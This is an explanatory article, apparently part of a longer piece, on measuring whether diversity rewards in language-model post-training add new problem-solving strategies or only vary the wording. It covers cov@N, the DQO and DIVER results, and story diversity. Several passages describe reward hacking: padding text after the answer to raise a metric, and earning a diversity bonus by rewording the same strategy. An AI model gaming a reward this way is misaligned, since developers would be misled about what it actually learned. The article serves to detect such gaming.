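Solutions can get longer without gaming, since a proof by cases can need more lines than a formula. A better test is to cut everything after the answer and compute the rewarded metric again. If the model trained with the bonus scores higher than the copy trained without it on the full texts but not on the cut ones, the difference came from padding. Comparing only solutions of similar length tests for padding before the answer, though less precisely.

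### A metric that training never used

If the rewarded metric goes up during training, the optimization worked. To find out whether anything else changed, the developer needs a metric that wasn't part of the reward, preferably one that responds to different features of the text. If the reward was based on BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, another metric that counts word sequences would add little.

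Different kinds of metrics can disagree even when nobody has trained against any of them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of language models, through the training stages after pretraining. The models' outputs converged in meaning, as measured by embeddings, but not in wording, so a check of wording alone would have missed the change. Embeddings alone might have overestimated the convergence, because by a third kind of measure, which tests whether texts contradict one another, the trained models still made logically distinct claims.

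For mathematics, a second metric is mainly useful as a warning. If it falls while the rewarded metric rises, something is probably wrong. If both rise, the model may still be rewording the same strategies, since embeddings also change with wording. Ruling that out requires counting the distinct strategies.

### Counting strategies with cov@N

Strategy coverage, or cov@N, is the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct solutions sampled from a model. Lee and colleagues estimate it by collecting M correct solutions to a problem, with M at least N, and having a judge sort them by strategy. If nᵢ of the solutions use strategy i, then:

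cov@N = sum over all strategies i of [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

The fraction is the probability that none of N solutions drawn from the M uses strategy i, so each term is the probability that at least one does. The model's score is the average over all problems.

Suppose the three ways of finishing the triangle problem count as three strategies, with 4, 1 and 1 solutions. Any draw of three solutions includes the bisector formula, because only two solutions don't use it. Each of the other strategies appears in the draw with probability 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. So cov@3 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

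The score also depends on how evenly a model uses its strategies. If 64 correct solutions divide into groups of 62, 1 and 1, cov@16 is 1.5, but if they divide into groups of 22, 21 and 21, it is almost exactly 3. A drop in coverage can therefore mean a strategy has disappeared or become rare, so it helps to report the total number of strategies found as well.

Because N is fixed, a model gains no advantage from getting more answers right. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. Their judge, GPT-5.2, grouped these into clusters in batches of up to eight, then merged clusters across batches by comparing one representative from each. Finding problems that several strategies can solve cost about $110 in model calls. A repeat of this test should use a held-out judge.

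### What the count found for DQO and DIVER

Lee and colleagues applied this test to DQO, which rewards spread-out embeddings, and to the two versions of DIVER, which reward low word overlap and unshared equations. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems for 100 steps. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and coverage on 150 MATH problems.

| Training | cov@16, 3B | cov@16, 7B | pass@1, 3B | pass@1, 7B | pass@32, 3B | pass@32, 7B |
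| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.302 | 1.956 | 15.19% | 19.10% | 60.30% | 66.52% |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.761 | 27.81% | 37.08% | 64.44% | 71.70% |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.508 | 26.48% | 31.86% | 63.85% | 66.20% |
| DIVER, text | 1.519 | 1.524 | 28.22% | 38.36% | 65.93% | 72.19% |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.573 | 29.31% | 39.42% | 66.67% | 71.11% |

Every trained model covered fewer strategies than the model it started from. This result is solid at 3 billion parameters, where Lee and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and the drop from the starting model was four to seven times the standard deviation between seeds. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the sorting, the starting model again covered more strategies than any of the trained ones.

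The comparison with GRPO is less clear. In the table, DQO and the equation version of DIVER score slightly higher than GRPO at 3B. Averaged over the three seeds, the scores were 1.71 for GRPO, 1.69 for DQO, 1.61 for DIVER with text and 1.75 for DIVER with equations, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.14. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Claude scored all three diversity methods below GRPO, but by less than 0.1.

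At 7B, all three scored 0.19 to 0.25 below GRPO. This larger gap is probably more than noise if results vary across seeds about as much as they do at 3B, but each 7B result comes from one run. The safest reading is that these rewards preserved strategies no better than using no diversity reward, and may have done worse on the larger model.

Longer training didn't restore the lost strategies. After 200 steps at 3B, coverage was 1.45 for GRPO, 1.59 for DQO and 1.45 for DIVER with text. GRPO's coverage fell much more than DIVER's between steps 100 and 200, so DIVER's deficit at step 100 may partly reflect earlier narrowing. DQO kept the most strategies, but its accuracy barely improved. Its pass@1 was 25.87%, compared with 31.39% for GRPO.

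The choice of problems limits these results more than the number of steps does. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if every 3B model, including the untrained one, got at least 16 of its 64 attempts right. The untrained model therefore already solves these problems at least a quarter of the time, but a second strategy should matter most on problems it hardly ever solves. A developer could extend the test to harder problems by using a smaller N. cov@4 needs only four correct solutions, although the estimate for each problem will be rough.

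The base models' scores may also be somewhat too high. The coverage test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, but a base model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a judge could mistake that reasoning for a separate strategy. Lee and colleagues removed such solutions by hand from the pairs they gave human annotators, but not from the coverage test. Having people check the rarest clusters would show how much this affects the scores.

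### Splitting the gain in the rewarded metric

Coverage can fall while the rewarded metric rises, and a simple calculation locates the rise. Textual diversity in DIVER is an average over pairs of solutions. Once a judge has sorted the solutions, each pair either shares a strategy or doesn't:

textual diversity = a × S + (1 − a) × D

Here a is the share of pairs with the same strategy, S is the average distance within those pairs, and D is the average distance within pairs with different strategies. The following invented numbers describe five correct solutions to one problem at two points in training.

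| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions per strategy | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| Same-strategy pairs (a) | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Distance within same-strategy pairs (S) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Distance within different-strategy pairs (D) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Textual diversity | 0.580 | 0.656 |

The metric rises by 0.076 even though the model now leans more heavily on one strategy. Lee and colleagues divide such a change into three terms, using the average of the earlier and later values wherever a quantity stays fixed:

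- Same-strategy pairs moved apart: 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = +0.100.
- Different-strategy pairs moved apart: 0.5 × (0.74 − 0.70) = +0.020.
- The mix of pairs changed: (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.50 − 0.72) = −0.044.

Only the change in the mix depends directly on how the model spreads its solutions over strategies, and here that change is negative. Same-strategy pairs account for 132% of the net gain because the worsening mix offsets part of their contribution.

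Lee and colleagues compared steps 25 and 100 of the DIVER model trained on textual diversity and found that 80.6% of the gain came from pairs that used the same strategy. They conclude that the model mostly learned to write the same strategies in more varied ways.

That conclusion is probably right, but the percentage needs a baseline. If rewording increased all distances by the same amount and the mix of pairs stayed the same, the same-strategy share of the gain would equal a. With coverage this low, most pairs probably share a strategy, so a figure near 80% could come from rewording that affects all pairs equally. The other 19.4% doesn't necessarily come from new strategies either, since rewording can also move different-strategy pairs apart. Reports of this split should therefore include a, S and D.

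The test of equation diversity avoids this difficulty by fixing the number of strategies in each set of solutions. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all used one strategy with sets that had two solutions from each of two strategies. Equation diversity rose sharply in the single-strategy sets but stayed fairly stable in the mixed ones, because the model had learned to write different equations for the same strategy.

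### Better accuracy without more strategies

DIVER still improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hu and colleagues report an average pass@32 of 70.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.6% for their baseline without a diversity reward and 63.3% for the untrained model. DIVER solved 26 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, while the untrained model and the best other method each solved 24. Average single-attempt accuracy also rose by 1.3 to 1.7 points on four other models, including a Llama model and one that writes much longer solutions.

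Lee and colleagues found smaller gains. Over three seeds with a 3B model, pass@1 was 28.4% for GRPO, 28.8% for DIVER with text and 29.3% for DIVER with equations. They trained for 100 steps, while Hu and colleagues trained their main model for 350, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that DIVER's diversity is "not merely surface-level". They cite its agreement with embedding similarity and a quality ranking. For each test problem, a DeepSeek model ranked the responses of five models by completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. DIVER came first in 76.4% of cases, and the next best method in 31.7%. The first-place percentages add up to 168%, so ties must have been common.

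The ranking is evidence that DIVER writes better solutions by this judge's standards, but not that it varies its strategies. The judge compared one model's response with another's and never compared DIVER's solutions with each other. A model that solved every problem in the same way but explained its solutions best would also come first.

Pass@k can't show whether a model varies its strategies either. If a model has only one strategy for a problem and its success rate rises from 5% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 81% to 97%. Similarly, Shypula and colleagues found that models scored higher on distinct behaviors mainly because more of their programs ran.

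Pass@k can even rise when average accuracy doesn't. For example, if a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 50%. If it instead solves each problem half the time, using a single method for each, pass@1 is still 50% but pass@32 is almost 100%. Pass@k also doesn't rise when a model learns a second strategy for a problem it already solves reliably.

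Measured diversity doesn't predict pass@k well. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of four training methods, the methods with the highest and lowest textual diversity (0.81 and 0.44) had similar average pass@8 scores (57.4% and 56.3%).

One plausible reason that rewarding different wording improves accuracy is that wording affects what the model writes next. Two solutions that follow the same plan but set up the algebra differently are less likely to contain the same mistake. A group is therefore more likely to include at least one correct rollout, which would give GRPO more groups to learn from.

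Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their experiment comparing more and less varied rollouts, the model generated 16 rollouts per problem and trained on the eight that scored highest or lowest on their two metrics. With the more varied rollouts, the share of problems with no correct rollout was 3.1 percentage points lower than with the less varied ones, and the share with only correct rollouts was 1.1 points lower. But selecting for variety may itself favor mixtures of correct and incorrect rollouts, so both shares could have fallen without the model getting better at finding answers.

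Varied wording may also be useful as training data. In the fine-tuning experiment by Lee and colleagues, the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on three formats was almost as accurate as the copy trained on three strategies when each wrote a single solution (68.3% against 69.0%). When each wrote three solutions in a row on OlympiadBench, the copy trained on three strategies did much better, averaging 67.6% against 55.5%. Learning several strategies therefore helped mainly when the model could use more than one, at least in this experiment. No copy was trained without variation, so it's unclear how much the three formats helped.

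A developer who only wants higher accuracy may be satisfied with a reward that produces surface variation. But if the developer needs different strategies, for example to show students several methods, accuracy isn't a reliable way to tell whether the reward worked.

### Stories that follow the same pattern

The same check applies to fiction. Stories have no exact counterpart to a strategy, but they can repeat a structure in new words. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines stories' emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls) and types of opening. Both became less varied in training, even with techniques meant to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge those techniques by word overlap and embeddings, which can miss that two stories share an arc if their characters and settings differ.

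The paper tentatively attributes the narrowing to a less obvious kind of reward hacking than padding. The preferences the model learns from seem to slightly favor certain arcs and openings, and training amplifies that bias. If so, the narrowing comes from the quality part of the reward. A diversity bonus computed from wording would do little to counter it, because the model can earn the bonus by varying its wording and still write the favored arc every time.

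*Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes existing metrics for measuring repeated words and distances between embeddings without specifying which properties of a story should vary. Its analysis of ordinary post-training found less variation in theme, emotion and style.

Naming the properties that should vary can help. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* reports more diverse stories after rewarding variation in genre, tone, style and the names in the text. It first trains the model further on a varied collection of creative writing, so that the reward has more varied stories to select from. But a model could vary all the rewarded properties and still open every story the same way. An audit should therefore include some properties the reward leaves out, such as the opening and the emotional arc.
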